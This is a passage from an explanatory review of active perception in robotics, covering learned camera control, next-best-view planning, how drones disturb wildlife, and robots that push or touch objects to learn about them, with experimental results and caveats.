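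In *SaPaVe*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) first trained a model on 200,000 labelled examples, each pairing an image and an instruction with the correct turn of the head. A rule-based program generated the labels. They then trained the model to control a humanoid robot's head, arms and hands together. The head and the rest of the body have separate output networks, so that learning one kind of movement interferes less with the other.

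In simulation, they compared the model with a version whose head camera stayed fixed. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts to move objects and to operate things with moving parts, such as drawers.

| Target at the start | Moving objects, fixed camera | Moving objects, active camera | Moving parts, fixed camera | Moving parts, active camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In plain view | 74 | 85 | 52 | 76 |
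| Obstructed | 46 | 78 | 27 | 70 |
| Out of view | 11 | 72 | 7 | 68 |

The average was 36.17% with the fixed camera, 52.33% with the fixed camera plus two wrist cameras, and 74.83% with the active camera.

On a real robot, the model succeeded 85% of the time, compared with 53.75% and 45% for two general-purpose robot models, GR00T N1 and π0. The main text doesn't give the number of trials. Liu and colleagues had also trained both of those models to move the camera, so the result compares ways of training a moving camera and can't show that a moving camera works better than a fixed one. Without the first stage of training, the score of Liu and colleagues' model fell to 53.75%.

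### Whether the looking helped

Li and colleagues warn in their review that when a robot with a moving camera succeeds at a task, that success alone can't show that choosing where to look helped. The robot's policy may have learned movements that happen to work, or may have started with better general knowledge of how to handle objects. They recommend separately measuring the quality of the observations, the choice of where to look, the control of the arm and the final result.

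In *Act, Sense, Act*, Li, Qiao and colleagues (2026) trained a wheeled humanoid to control its viewpoint and hands together. They used 22 hours of data from people wearing head-mounted cameras, then about 0.9 hours of robot data for each task. Over five tasks with 30 trials each, the robot succeeded 83.3% of the time, compared with 16.7% for the best of four existing methods. All the robots tested could move their cameras, so these results don't show how well a robot with a fixed camera would have done.

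One task was to find a croissant that might be on the left or the right of the table. Some existing methods mostly turned the head the same way, whatever the camera showed. A robot that always turns left will bring the croissant into view about half the time, and its successes alone would look like evidence of searching. Another method, π0.5, got the croissant into view in an average of 116.6 seconds, faster than most other methods. But it did so by wandering, often failed to stop when the croissant appeared, and completed only 5 of 30 trials. Li, Qiao and colleagues call this "illusory exploration".

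The researchers tested their own robot's searching more directly by disabling its grasp and moving or removing the croissant over ten minutes. The robot kept scanning while the croissant was missing, fixed on it when it came back into view, and resumed scanning when it disappeared again. This is better evidence that the camera's movements depended on what it saw than a success rate would be.

Two of the earlier comparisons also hold up fairly well. When the shelf moved after EyeRobot had grasped the eraser, the robot couldn't have known the new position without seeing it. In SaPaVe's simulation, the active camera gained 11 points on moving objects in plain view and 61 points when they were out of view, as one would expect if finding the target mattered. The 24-point gain on drawers and similar objects in plain view is harder to explain this way, and a better-placed fixed camera might have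 reduced it.

A tougher comparison would be with a camera that moves without regard to what it sees, such as one that sweeps from side to side on a timer. If that did as well, the robot would need a moving camera but not a learned policy for pointing it. In the closest test to this, Kerr and colleagues had the simulated eye search for a given patch of a 360-degree photograph. Random movement brought the patch into view 28.1% of the time, compared with 66.5% for the best trained eye. This test had no arm and rewarded searching directly, so it shows that the eye learned to search but not how much searching helps with a task.

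### Crops and exposure settings

A robot model can also select among images without controlling the camera. In *VLA-Thinker*, Wang, Bao and colleagues (2026) describe a model that writes out its reasoning, can ask for an enlarged region of a camera frame, and then moves the arm. They present this as actively revisiting the environment. But the zoom is the model's only visual tool, and it returns part of an image the robot already has, so it could not have found a towel behind EyeRobot's camera.

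The training gave the model little guidance about where to zoom. A larger model first wrote example reasoning, with zooms at the moments when the gripper opened or closed. In later training, the reward depended only on completing the task and using the right format. The model scored 97.5% on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks, 6.5 points above the model it started from. That comparison doesn't separate the effect of zooming from the effects of the written reasoning and the extra training.

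A camera can gather new evidence without moving by changing its settings. If a long exposure has turned a sunlit label plain white, cropping the image won't recover the letters, but a second picture with a shorter exposure may show them. In *AI Should Sense Better, Not Just Scale Bigger*, Baek, Park and colleagues (2025) argue that systems should adjust exposure and sensitivity to suit the model that will process the image. They cite Lens, a method that picks the settings for each scene and raised image classification accuracy by up to 47.58 points without changing the model. With ideal settings, a network with 5 million parameters could outperform one with 632 million.

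These are best cases from single images, some of them from the team's own earlier studies. A robot would have to choose its settings while it and the scene were moving, and Li and colleagues note that a longer exposure helps in the dark but blurs moving objects. Baek and colleagues also report that the images that work best for a model differ from those that look best to people, which could be awkward for someone supervising a robot through the same camera. Still, changing the exposure is close to a pure sensing action, at least if the camera adds no light of its own.

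### What a turning camera changes

Turning a camera has more lasting effects, because the next view starts from wherever the last turn ended. Kerr and colleagues noticed that EyeRobot had more trouble switching from the bucket to the towel than the other way around. Turning also shifts the whole image, so a tracking system has to separate the camera's movement from the target's.

When a robot's camera turns away from something, the robot may keep no record of it. EyeRobot's hand network works from a single frame, so once a towel leaves the view, the network has no image of where it was. Xiong and colleagues report that their robot can't remember which places it has already searched. The robot in *Act, Sense, Act* keeps five earlier frames from the past five seconds, along with a record of its own movements. When Li, Qiao and colleagues removed this memory, the robot's success rate fell from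 83.3% to 40.7%. A robot may also fail to see a person reaching into a part of the workspace that its camera isn't facing.

People who notice where a camera is pointing may hold an object up for it, or wait for it to turn towards them before reaching in. EyeRobot's recordings could not have captured such reactions, because people near a 360-degree camera cannot see which way a simulated eye will later point. They can see the real robot's eye turn, and one of the robot's tasks is to hand a brush to a person. The robot completed 14 of 15 handovers after successful grasps, but Kerr and colleagues did not study whether the eye's movements affected what the person did.

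## Planning the next viewpoint for a robot arm or drone

EyeRobot learned from reward where to point its camera, and it is hard to tell from its network's weights why it makes any particular turn. Many other robots use an explicit planner, which lists possible camera poses, scores each one and moves the camera to the highest-scoring pose. Roboticists call this pose the next-best view, the one expected to add the most useful evidence after accounting for the effort of reaching it. *Receding-Horizon Next-Best-View Planning for Highly Occluded Target Perception* (Yildiz and Raja, 2026) traces the problem to a 1985 paper by Connolly on automated 3D modelling. Connolly's method repeatedly chose the view expected to expose the most unmapped space.

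### One round of planning

Yildiz and Raja's planner moves a depth camera on the end of a robot arm to inspect a target, such as a coffee mug, behind panels. The planner has information about the target's location but not its shape.

The robot keeps a map that divides the space into small cubes called voxels. For each voxel, it stores the probability that something solid is there and the probability that the voxel belongs to the target, such as a mug. A voxel with a 50% chance of belonging to the mug has 1 bit of uncertainty.

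The planner then generates random camera positions within a permitted region, always aiming the camera at the target. Li and colleagues warn that planners can choose promising poses that the arm can't reach. *Reactive Exploration of Unknown Environments for Redundant Robots using Virtual Model Control* (2026) describes several remedies. One planner searches for a collision-free path to the chosen pose. Another weighs the expected information, the effort of moving, and how freely the arm could move once it arrived.

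To predict what a position would reveal, the planner traces imaginary rays from the camera through the map. A ray reaches a voxel only if everything in front of it is empty, so the planner multiplies that voxel's uncertainty by

T = Πⱼ (1 − pⱼ),

where pⱼ is the probability that the j-th voxel in front is solid. If three voxels are in the way and each has a 50% chance of being solid, T is 0.125, and only an eighth of the uncertainty behind them counts. The planner also adds a bonus for regions that are probably solid but that it hasn't yet identified. The total is a rough stand-in for information gain.

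*Object- and Task-Aware Active Perception for Safe Navigation of Mobile Manipulators* (2026) describes a mobile robot that traces rays in much the same way to aim the camera on its hand. The robot gives more weight to uncertainty in the parts of the map that matter for the route its base is about to take.

Next come the costs. A general score for a view v is

score(v) = G(v) − λd(v) − μρ(v),

where G is the predicted information, d is the distance the camera must move, ρ is the risk, and λ and μ are weights that the designer chooses. Yildiz and Raja set λ to 2.0 per metre. They have no separate term for risk and instead keep the camera out of the space that holds the target and panels.

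The arm moves, the camera takes a real picture, and the planner merges it into the map and starts again. If the visible share of the target region grows by less than 1.5 percentage points in each of four consecutive rounds, an escape rule sends the camera to the farthest of a set of reachable positions.

Yildiz and Raja's planner stops once it has used all its allowed views or gathered the required information about the target. The robot in *Gaussian Process-Based Active Exploration Strategies in Vision and Touch* (2025) can also stop when the best remaining view is expected to add less than a set amount of information. In simulation, the expected information gain fell steadily as the robot took pictures. On the real robot, it usually fell noticeably only after three or four pictures, and the camera images were noisy around reflective surfaces and sharp edges. A threshold tuned in simulation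 might therefore stop a real robot at the wrong time.

### When the best next view is a poor first move

Suppose a robot arm has to find out which of eight bins in a row are full. Each bin is equally likely to be full or empty, so the robot starts with 8 bits of uncertainty and removes 1 bit for each bin it sees into. View A, in the middle, shows bins 2 to 6. View B, on the left, shows bins 1 to 4, and view C, on the right, shows bins 5 to 8. The camera starts 30 cm from A and 50 cm from both B and C. A is 40 cm from both B and C, which are 80 cm apart. The planner subtracts 1 bit from the information gained for each metre the camera travels.

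| First view | Gain (bits) | Cost | Net | Best second view | New gain (bits) | Cost | Net for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0.3 | 4.7 | C | 2 | 0.4 | 6.3 |
| B | 4 | 0.5 | 3.5 | C | 4 | 0.8 | 6.7 |
| C | 4 | 0.5 | 3.5 | B | 4 | 0.8 | 6.7 |

A greedy planner takes the view with the best immediate score, so it goes to A first. But A overlaps both other views, so moving to C next adds only two new bins, for a total of 6.3. Starting at B scores less at first, but B and C together show every bin and score 6.7. If the greedy planner made a third move, to B, it would see the one remaining bin, but its total would only reach 6.5.

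A receding-horizon planner scores sequences of views. With a horizon of two, it would find that B and C make the best pair and might start with B. It would carry out only that first move, take a picture, and plan again from the updated map. If the picture from B showed a carton blocking the way to C, the robot could change its plan.

Yildiz and Raja's planner compares ten sequences of three views in each round. It updates a copy of the map after each imagined view, so a later view gets less credit for showing what an earlier one would already have shown.

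Planners often give later views less weight because predictions about them are less reliable. If the second view's score is multiplied by a fraction γ, then going to A and then C is worth 4.7 + 1.6γ, and going to B and then C is worth 3.5 + 3.2γ. Starting at B scores higher only if γ is above 0.75. Yildiz and Raja use 0.85, which would favor B. A planner with γ set to 0.5 would start at A, even though it looks two views ahead.

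### When greedy choice is good enough

The greedy planner loses in this example because the views overlap, but overlap also limits how much it can lose. Let f(S) be the information that a set of views S provides. The function f is submodular if a view never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller set contained in it:

f(S ∪ {v}) − f(S) ≥ f(T ∪ {v}) − f(T), whenever S ⊆ T and v is not in T.

View C, for instance, adds 4 bits on its own but only 2 once the robot has view A. If f is also zero for no views and never falls when a view is added, then k views chosen greedily provide at least 1 − (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the information in the best k views, by a standard result in optimisation. That fraction is 75% for two views and falls towards 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, as k grows. In the example, the greedy pair provides 7 of the 8 bits, or 87.5%.

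The guarantee applies to the information gained, not to the score after subtracting a penalty for movement. That penalty depends on the order of the views, and it can make an extra view lower the score. The guarantee also assumes the robot can choose any candidate view at any step, but *Reactive Exploration* notes that planners for arms usually keep to poses within or at the edge of space already known to be free. A first view that shows little of the target may therefore be valuable because it shows that a better pose is safe to reach.

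Some kinds of information are not submodular. A single picture shows the direction of a small mark on a wall but may reveal almost nothing about its distance. A second picture from another position fixes the distance by triangulation, so it is more informative after the first picture than on its own. If only the distance matters, a greedy planner may give both pictures low scores and take neither.

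### Testing a longer horizon

Yildiz and Raja compared their planner with random movement and with GradientNBV, a greedy planner that uses the same estimate of what a view will reveal. GradientNBV starts from one view and improves it in small steps. In simulation, they surrounded a mug and a model rabbit with increasing numbers of panels and gave each planner 20 views. The table gives the percentages of the target region that the camera saw and of the initially hidden surface that it later saw.

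| Scene | Region seen, three-view horizon | Region seen, greedy | Hidden surface seen, three-view horizon | Hidden surface seen, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug, one panel | 91.6 | 88.8 | 90.3 | 81.2 |
| Mug, three panels | 63.8 | 34.2 | 85.5 | 7.4 |
| Mug, five panels | 56.9 | 34.0 | 71.2 | 7.0 |
| Rabbit, two panels | 54.0 | 60.6 | 71.9 | 68.4 |
| Rabbit, five panels | 31.4 | 4.5 | 24.7 | 2.0 |

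The longer horizon helped most when panels hid much of the target. On a tomato plant without panels, the greedy planner covered 95.7% of the target region and the longer-horizon planner 92.8%. The greedy planner moved the camera 0.49 metres and evaluated 20 views, while the longer-horizon planner moved it 1.77 metres and evaluated 600. Random movement covered 91.5%, so neither planner improved coverage much on this plant.

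The greedy planner may have done poorly partly because it stayed too close to where it started. Averaged over all the rabbit scenes, it moved the camera 0.42 metres and saw 26.4% of the region, while random movement covered 1.52 metres and saw 33.0%. The longer-horizon planner moved about as far as the random one, 1.50 metres, but saw 41.1%, so distance alone doesn't explain why it saw more.

Yildiz and Raja also varied the horizon of their own planner on the mug with three panels. With ten sequences per round, the camera saw 63.8% of the region with a horizon of three views, 37.0% with two and 36.3% with one. With a horizon of one view and 30 candidates, which needed as much computation as the three-view planner, it saw 34.5%. They conclude that the gain comes from the longer horizon, not from extra computation. The 30-candidate version moved the camera only 0.64 metres in total, perhaps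 because it found more good scores close by. But the one-view version with ten candidates moved it 2.75 metres and did little better, so a lack of movement can't explain the whole gap. Oddly, a horizon of two views was barely better than a horizon of one.

The results on a real arm were less clear. With four panels around a mug and ten views per method, the camera saw 90.2% of the region using the longer-horizon planner, 88.0% using random movement and 78.6% using the greedy planner. The longer-horizon planner also produced the most accurate 3D model, although its score was only 0.222 on a scale from 0 to 1. With fewer panels, it had the lowest coverage of the three, at 83.8%, compared with 99.2% for the greedy planner. Yildiz and Raja give no margins of error for these tests, so the evidence for a longer horizon comes mainly from their simulations.

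### Planners with learned parts

A designer can keep the planning loop and train only the step that scores the views. *VIN-NBV* (Frahm, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) does this because counting how much of a surface the camera has seen can be misleading. If a fence partly hides a wall, the area may count as covered after one picture even though the 3D model still has holes there. The paper's network predicts how much a new view would reduce the 3D model's error.

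To train the network, they rendered 120 views around each object and used the true 3D shape to calculate how much each view would improve the model. The network learned to predict this improvement from the pictures already taken and the proposed view's position. Predicting an exact figure worked poorly on new objects, so they sorted the improvements into 15 grades. Early pictures nearly always help more than late ones, so they graded each view against others at the same stage.

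On a test set of houses, the error after 20 pictures was 0.20 cm, measured as Chamfer distance (how far points on the model lie from the true surface and vice versa). Evenly spread views gave 0.41 cm, and the best earlier planner, GenNBV, gave 0.33 cm. GenNBV had learned by reinforcement learning to maximise coverage. Frahm and colleagues took the other methods' figures from the GenNBV paper and followed its test set-up. They also compared the learned score with a coverage score in their own greedy loop, and the learned score improved the reconstruction by about 30%. This comparison is more useful because only the score changed. The houses were computer renderings, so these figures don't include errors from a real camera or a real robot's movements.

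Lu, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Hestia*, trained a network to choose a drone's next view without a list of candidates. One part of the network picks a point to look at, and another picks where to fly. The reward depends on how many new voxel faces the camera sees. Each voxel has six faces, so the drone still earns a reward for photographing the back of a wall after it has seen the front. A collision cancels this reward, unsafe moves incur a small penalty, and software shifts the chosen position to the nearest point free of obstacles.

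Lu and colleagues set γ to 0.1, so the reward from the following view counts for a tenth and the one after that for a hundredth. They did this so that training wouldn't credit a poor view with large rewards that came later. In the eight-bin example, a planner with this setting would start at A.

In simulation on 400 shapes from three datasets, Hestia's coverage was at least 4% higher than that of earlier methods, and its Chamfer distance was half as large. When each method could take only five pictures, Hestia's coverage was at least 12% higher. The researchers also ran Hestia on a real drone with an ordinary colour camera and a second network that estimated depth, and they present this as evidence that the method is feasible.

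Designers deliberately built planning into all three systems, but the systems differ in how much of it can be inspected. An engineer can print the ten sequences that Yildiz and Raja's planner scored, check each score, and see which sequence the planner would have chosen with a different horizon or movement penalty. Frahm and colleagues' network doesn't show the reasons for its scores, but the candidates and the rule for choosing among them are written down. Hestia's reward, discount and collision rule are explicit, but it has no list of rejected views to examine.

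A planner can choose only from its list of candidates. Bajcsy and colleagues describe a salad-making robot that can't see its knife because a bowl is in the way. The robot could look from another position or move the bowl. If every candidate is a camera pose, the planner can't choose to move the bowl.

### How animals respond to a drone

Apart from collisions, none of these three planners' scores accounts for how moving the camera affects the scene. That is reasonable when the camera is viewing a mug, but an animal may react to a drone that is only observing it.

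In a 2015 study, Mark Ditmer and colleagues fitted four wild black bears in Minnesota with heart monitors and GPS collars. Science News' *A UFO would stress out a bear* reported that they then made 18 flights with a small drone, each 20 metres above a bear. One bear's heart rate rose from 41 to 162 beats per minute. Over the next 28 hours it travelled nearly 7 kilometres, into a neighbouring female's territory, although we can't tell from a single journey whether the drone was the cause. The bears' heart rates returned to normal within about half an hour.

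The largest increases in the wild bears' heart rates ranged from 47 to 123 beats per minute, according to a follow-up by Ditmer, Werden and colleagues (2019), *Bears habituate to the repeated exposure of a novel stimulus*. The bears often showed no outward sign of fear, so a drone's camera could film a bear that looked calm and miss the main effect of the drone's approach, the rise in heart rate.

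The follow-up tested whether bears get used to drones. Ditmer and colleagues made 80 flights 15 metres above five captive bears in spring and autumn. Each bear's largest heart rate increase was between 41 and 73 beats per minute. By the third week, the average increase on the first flight of the day was below 10 beats per minute, and the bears remained tolerant after 118 days without flights. These bears were already used to people and lawnmowers, so wild bears might take longer to adapt. Ditmer and colleagues also warn that bears that get used to mechanical noise may become less wary of other human threats.

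In *Best practice guidance for recreational and professional drones near colonial breeding birds*, Velilla, Hijner and colleagues (2025) flew drones towards ten colonies in the Dutch Wadden Sea 1,492 times, at heights of 5 to 50 metres. They counted a colony as disturbed if more than 10% of its birds took off. By this measure, 111 flights (7.4%) disturbed a colony. The rate was about 17% for Sandwich terns and about 16% for common terns, but no flight disturbed the spoonbills.

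These percentages probably understate the effect on sensitive species. After a disturbance, Velilla and colleagues generally continued only at greater heights, so they made fewer low flights over the terns. Every flight at 20 metres disturbed the Sandwich terns. Birds that stayed on their nests may also have been stressed, although Geldart, Barnas and colleagues (2022), in *A colonial-nesting seabird shows no heart-rate response to drone-based population surveys*, found no heart-rate response in nesting eider ducks when a drone flew 30 metres above them.

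Using several drones to get more views may disturb animals more. In *Wildlife Responses to Drone Noise*, Afridi, Laporte-Devylder and colleagues (2026) report that zebras in Kenya reacted more strongly on average to two drones than to one. The study included only 13 flights, and the two-drone flights lasted about twice as long and used different heights, so the number of drones may not explain the difference.

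Suppose a planner directs a drone to count nesting terns. A lower flight gives a sharper picture, so a score based on information and distance alone may favour it. If the terns take off, the picture will show empty nests, and the planner's map will still include the birds seen in earlier pictures. The guarantee for greedy choice also no longer applies, because it assumes that taking one view doesn't change what the next will show.

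A designer could add a penalty for disturbing animals, but its size would depend on the species and on how used the animals are to drones. The penalty would also have to start at very different distances for different species. Common terns took off when the drone was as far as 173 metres from the edge of the colony, while the only disturbance among cormorants occurred at 6 metres.

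## Pushing, opening and touching objects to see them

Li and colleagues point out that clutter may block every viewpoint a robot can reach without a collision. A better camera planner wouldn't help then, but the robot might still push an obstacle aside, as the salad-making robot could with its bowl.

Some evidence isn't visible from any viewpoint. A picture of a closed box doesn't show how heavy it is or how easily it slides, and a picture of a cupboard may not show whether the door swings or slides. A robot can find out by applying a force and observing what happens, which roboticists call interactive perception. The survey *Interactive Perception* (Bohg, Hausman and colleagues, 2016) applies the term to any forceful interaction that makes perception easier, such as pushing an object, shaking a tray, or sliding a fingertip along a surface to identify the material. A fingertip touch that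 leaves the surface unchanged is also a pure sensing action.

The survey describes an experiment by the psychologist James Gibson in which people had to find a reference object among a set of irregular shapes. They were right 49% of the time with a single image, 72% when they watched the shapes rotate, and 99% when they could touch and turn them. Touch may not explain all of the gain from 72% to 99%, because people who turn an object themselves also choose which side to look at.

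### Why it helps to know the push

Bohg and colleagues distinguish two benefits of contact. It creates sensory signals that would not otherwise exist, and a robot that knows what it did can interpret those signals better. They illustrate this with two Lego blocks, one on top of the other. While the blocks are still, a robot can't easily tell whether it is looking at one object or two, even if it zooms in or moves its camera. If a person lifts the upper block, the robot can see that there are two. But the block moves straight up, so the robot may wrongly conclude that a sliding joint connects them. If the robot lifts the block itself, it also feels the blocks hold together and then separate when it pulls hard enough, which shows that there is no joint.

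The survey calls the second benefit the "action perception regularity": the same action in the same conditions tends to produce the same readings. Suppose a robot wants to know an object's mass, m, and observes how far the object moves, o. If it knows the push, a, it can use P(o|m,a). If someone else pushed and the robot doesn't know how hard, it has to average over the possible pushes:

P(o|m) = Σₐ P(a) P(o|m,a).

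Many different masses can then explain the same movement.

A box sliding across a floor makes this concrete. A short push with impulse J (force multiplied by time) gives the box a speed of J/m. Friction then stops it after a distance

d = J² / (2μgm²),

where μ is the coefficient of friction and g is the acceleration due to gravity. If μ is 0.3 and the box slides 17 cm, it must have started at about 1 metre per second. A robot that knows it pushed with 0.5 newton-seconds can work out that the box weighs 0.5 kg. A robot that only watched can't rule out a push twice as hard on a box twice as heavy.

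If the robot doesn't know the friction either, the slide gives it only the product μm², and pushing harder gives the same product again. Lifting the box would measure m directly, and the robot could then use the slide to solve for μ. The robot therefore learns more from a different kind of contact than from repeating the first one. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 system by Dutta, Burdet and Kaboli that selects pushes and pulls on a similar principle, combining vision and touch to infer mass, centre of mass and friction.

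### Taking a heap apart

Robots were disturbing scenes to see them at about the time that active perception became a research subject. In 1988, Tsikos and Bajcsy argued in *Segmentation via Manipulation* that vision, or any other sensing without contact, usually can't divide a static scene into separate objects unless there are visible gaps between them or the system already knows a great deal about them. Neural networks trained on many examples now separate the objects in a heap fairly well, but the training supplies a kind of prior knowledge, and the Lego blocks would still be difficult for them.

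Tsikos and Bajcsy proposed that a robot arm should pick, push and shake the objects in a scene until it was simple enough for the vision system. Their reason, given in a companion report, was that perception is much easier with one object at a time. In their test case, the arm separated a random heap into sets of similar shapes.

The goal in *Segmentation via Manipulation* was an empty or orderly scene, so the robot found out what was in the heap by taking it apart. This is fine if the heap needed sorting anyway, but not if someone wanted to know how the objects were originally arranged.

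A robot can become certain about a scene without sensing it. Bohg and colleagues' survey describes a method by Erdmann and Mason that tilts a tray through a planned series of angles. The part on the tray slides against the walls until it reaches one particular orientation, regardless of how it started. The robot then knows the part's current orientation, but not its original one. The survey treats this method as related to interactive perception, but not an example of it, because it uses no sensory feedback.

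### Searching a bin for a hidden object

In *Mechanical Search*, Danielczuk, Kurenkov and colleagues (2019) built a robot that looks for a known object under a heap in a bin. The robot has a two-jaw gripper, a suction cup and an overhead camera that records colour and depth.

At each step, a neural network divides the image into visible objects, and a second network compares each one with pictures of the target. The robot then ranks the objects by priority. Most of the policies tested put the target first if the robot has recognised it. They order the rest either at random or by visible area, largest first, because a large object is more likely to be hiding the target.

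The robot works down this list, looking for a grasp. A separate program scores possible grasps on each object, and the robot carries out the best one if its score passes a threshold. On the real robot, the threshold was 0.1 for the target and 0.3 or 0.5 for everything else, so the robot accepted riskier grasps on the target. If no grasp passes and the policy allows pushing, the robot goes through the list again, looking for a push. A valid push starts where the gripper fits, and its path runs through the object's centre of mass, pointing as closely as possible toward the emptiest part of the bin.

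The search succeeds when the robot grasps the target. It fails if no grasp or push is available, if the robot has chosen to push more than three times in a row, or if the target leaves the bin by accident. The search is also limited to two actions for each object in the original heap.

Danielczuk and colleagues ran 15,000 simulated trials and 300 real ones. The table gives the results for heaps of 15 objects, with 1,000 simulated and 50 real trials per policy. The action counts are averages over successful searches.

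| Order of priority | Simulated success | Actions | Real success | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 88.8% | 11.26 | 92% | 10.87 |
| Target, then random | 89.7% | 8.55 | 90% | 6.71 |
| Target, then random, with pushing | 94.3% | 8.87 | 98% | 6.31 |
| Target, then largest | 90.3% | 6.35 | 94% | 4.85 |
| Target, then largest, with pushing | 93.3% | 6.51 | 96% | 6.00 |
| A person's choice | Not tested | Not tested | 98% | 3.06 |

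The paper's abstract gives a success rate of over 95%, but only some of these policies reached it. Pushing raised the simulated success rate by 3 to 4.6 percentage points. The differences on the real robot were not statistically significant, and the policies with pushing also used a stricter threshold for grasps, so the real-robot trials can't isolate the effect of pushing.

The last row comes from trials in which a person looked at the camera image and chose which object to grasp or push, while the robot planned and carried out the movement as before. People pushed in 26% of their actions, compared with about 6% for the policies that allowed pushing. They often pushed early, when the target was out of sight, because one push can spread several objects across the bin while a grasp removes only one. Under those policies, the robot pushed only when it couldn't grasp anything, so it seems to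 have missed much of this benefit.

None of these policies calculates what an action should reveal, and visible area is only a rough substitute. A follow-up, *X-Ray* (2020), trained a network to predict where in the heap the target could be and chose actions to shrink that region as much as possible, which is closer to maximising information gain. Its median number of actions was about 20% lower than that of two simpler policies. The robot found the target in 87% of 1,000 simulated heaps and in all 20 real ones.

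The failures in *Mechanical Search* show how a robot's actions during a search can make the search fail. Between 85% and 90% of the simulated failures occurred because the robot couldn't find an acceptable action, typically after objects had ended up in the corners of the bin, where the gripper couldn't reach them without a collision. In nearly all the others, the target accidentally left the bin. This happened more often with pushing, which sometimes drove objects over the wall.

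### Choosing between looking and pushing

The searching robot had a fixed camera, so it never had to decide whether contact was necessary. In *Zero-shot Interactive Perception*, Sripada, Guerin and Ghalamzan (2026) gave a robot arm that choice. The arm has a camera on its wrist and receives a question such as "What is under the eraser?" It can move the camera, push an object, pick one up and put it elsewhere, or hold one in front of a second camera.

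GPT-4o, a vision-language model, makes the decisions without training on the tasks. It first judges whether the current picture is enough to answer the question. If it isn't, other software outlines the relevant object and draws possible actions on the picture. For pushes, the software draws two lines through the middle of the object along its main axes and four more near its edges, each with a labelled start and end. The model chooses a line by its labels, the arm follows it, and the cycle repeats up to five times. A memory stores earlier pictures, actions and the model's stated reasons for those actions.

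The robot needs the memory because a push can change what the question refers to. Once the eraser has moved, "under the eraser" refers to a different place, so the robot has to remember where the eraser was. In a similar task, the robot had to move a block and read the writing beneath it, and it succeeded in all ten trials.

Success ranged from 20% to 100% across eight tasks with ten trials each. These rates depend heavily on the model. GPT-4o found a pen drive under Lego blocks in six of ten trials and the older GPT-4 Turbo in none, so newer models may well do better.

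One task allows a comparison between looking and pushing. The robot had to say what was in a cup (a strawberry) with a book leaning in front of the cup. It succeeded once in ten trials when it could only move its camera, eight times when it could only push, and seven times when it could choose either.

The case for contact is weaker than it looks because the camera often reached a good position. In six trials, the model saw a red object in the cup but failed to recognise it. Sripada and colleagues attribute these failures to the book's shadow. A longer exposure or a lamp might have solved the problem without touching anything. The robot had neither option, so the result shows that pushing was better than moving this camera, but not that the task required a push.

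Another robot works by touch alone. In *Real-World Reinforcement Learning of Active Perception Behaviors* (2025), a small, inexpensive arm has to pick up a candy measuring 1 by 1 by 2 cm. It receives the candy's starting position and its own joint angles, but no pictures. It has to tell from those angles when the gripper has closed on something, and then lift. For example, if the gripper closes further than the candy's width should allow, it has probably missed.

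### The costs of contact

Li and colleagues note that physical interaction may damage an object, move it to where it is harder to observe, create a state the robot can't undo, or interfere with the rest of the task. They don't measure how often these problems occur, but the experiments above include some examples.

In the strawberry task, Sripada and colleagues also tested MOKA, an earlier method that had to choose its pushes from points on a fixed grid. It succeeded in five of ten trials and often pushed the cup or the base of the book by mistake, sometimes toppling the cup. After a bad camera move, the robot would have had a useless picture but could have moved the camera back. But a toppled cup may spill its contents, and the robot may not be able to put them back even if it can stand the cup up again.

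A change is reversible in practice if the robot can restore everything that matters with reasonable time and effort. The robot can usually undo opening a drawer by closing it, but it can't restore a broken seal. Reversibility also depends on what the robot recorded beforehand. For example, it could put a stack of papers back in order only if it had recorded the original order.

The results of contact are also hard to predict. Bohg and colleagues note that roboticists understand well how a scene looks from different viewpoints, but lack comparably rich and tractable models of what happens when a robot pushes something. A box may slide, tip or catch on a crack in the floor, depending on details that the camera can't detect. Some of those details, such as friction, may be exactly what the push was meant to reveal, so the robot is worse at predicting damage when it knows less about the object.

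In the survey, most methods that predicted the results of contact planned only one step ahead. Such a method could push a box against a wall to see one side, even if this hid the label on the other. Planning further ahead would help when an action makes later evidence harder to get.

Disturbing the scene more can also improve the measured results. One of the hardest tasks for Sripada and colleagues' robot was to read the underside of an eraser wedged between two objects, and it succeeded in two of ten trials. After the model saw two worked examples, the robot succeeded in seven, partly because it waited until the eraser was completely free before grasping it. Sometimes it cleared away everything nearby, including a container and a Lego structure that a human expert would have left alone. The paper's abstract says the system preserves the integrity of other objects, but the paper measures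 only success, distance travelled and final position, not how many objects the robot disturbed.

### When contact is worth it

Li and colleagues propose that contact is most appropriate when moving the camera or the robot can't safely supply the evidence and the expected information justifies the risk of disturbing the scene. If looking and touching would both provide enough evidence, the system should choose the safer one.

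The box whose label is equally likely to be on the far side or the underside shows why the first condition is useful. Suppose turning the box over has a 10% chance of breaking what's inside. A robot that turns it over first always takes that risk. A robot that drives round first has to turn the box over only if the label isn't on the far side, which halves the overall risk to 5%. If it does turn the box over, it already knows the label is on the underside.

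The second condition is harder to apply. Information and damage have no common unit, so someone has to decide how much information would justify breaking a cup. The robot must also estimate the chance of breaking it, which is difficult for the reasons above. A designer can build that decision into the robot's objective as a penalty for damage, or limit how hard the arm may push. Katz, Kazemi and colleagues (2012), in *Clearing a Pile of Unknown Objects using Interactive Perception*, relied on compliant motions, in which the arm gives way when it meets resistance. This protects the robot and the objects, but a gentle push can still knock over a cup.

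### When one push serves two purposes

Katz and colleagues' robot pokes a pile to check where one object ends and another begins, then grasps an object to remove it. Since it alternates between poking and grasping, an observer can tell fairly easily which actions are for sensing and which are for the task.

Many robots use the same movement to learn about an object and to carry out their task. Bohg and colleagues describe robots that open doors and drawers without knowing in advance how these move. As the robot pulls, the path of its hand shows where the hinge is or which way the drawer slides, and the robot uses this to guide the rest of the pull. The arm that picks up the candy works in a similar way, because closing the gripper both tests whether the candy is there and begins the grasp.

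A reward can combine the purposes too. Danielczuk and colleagues suggest a natural reward for their search task, although their policies don't use it because it is hard to compute:

R = vₜ₊₁ − vₜ,

where v is the robot's estimate of how reliably it could grasp the target. A push that uncovers the target raises v, and so does one that frees it from a corner. If both raise v by the same amount, they earn the same reward. Over a whole search, the rewards add up to the final value of v minus the first, with nothing subtracted for what happened to the other objects.

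A log of the robot's movements may therefore show that it pushed a cup but not whether it was trying to see behind the cup or clear a path. The Tetris players' keypresses were ambiguous in the same way.

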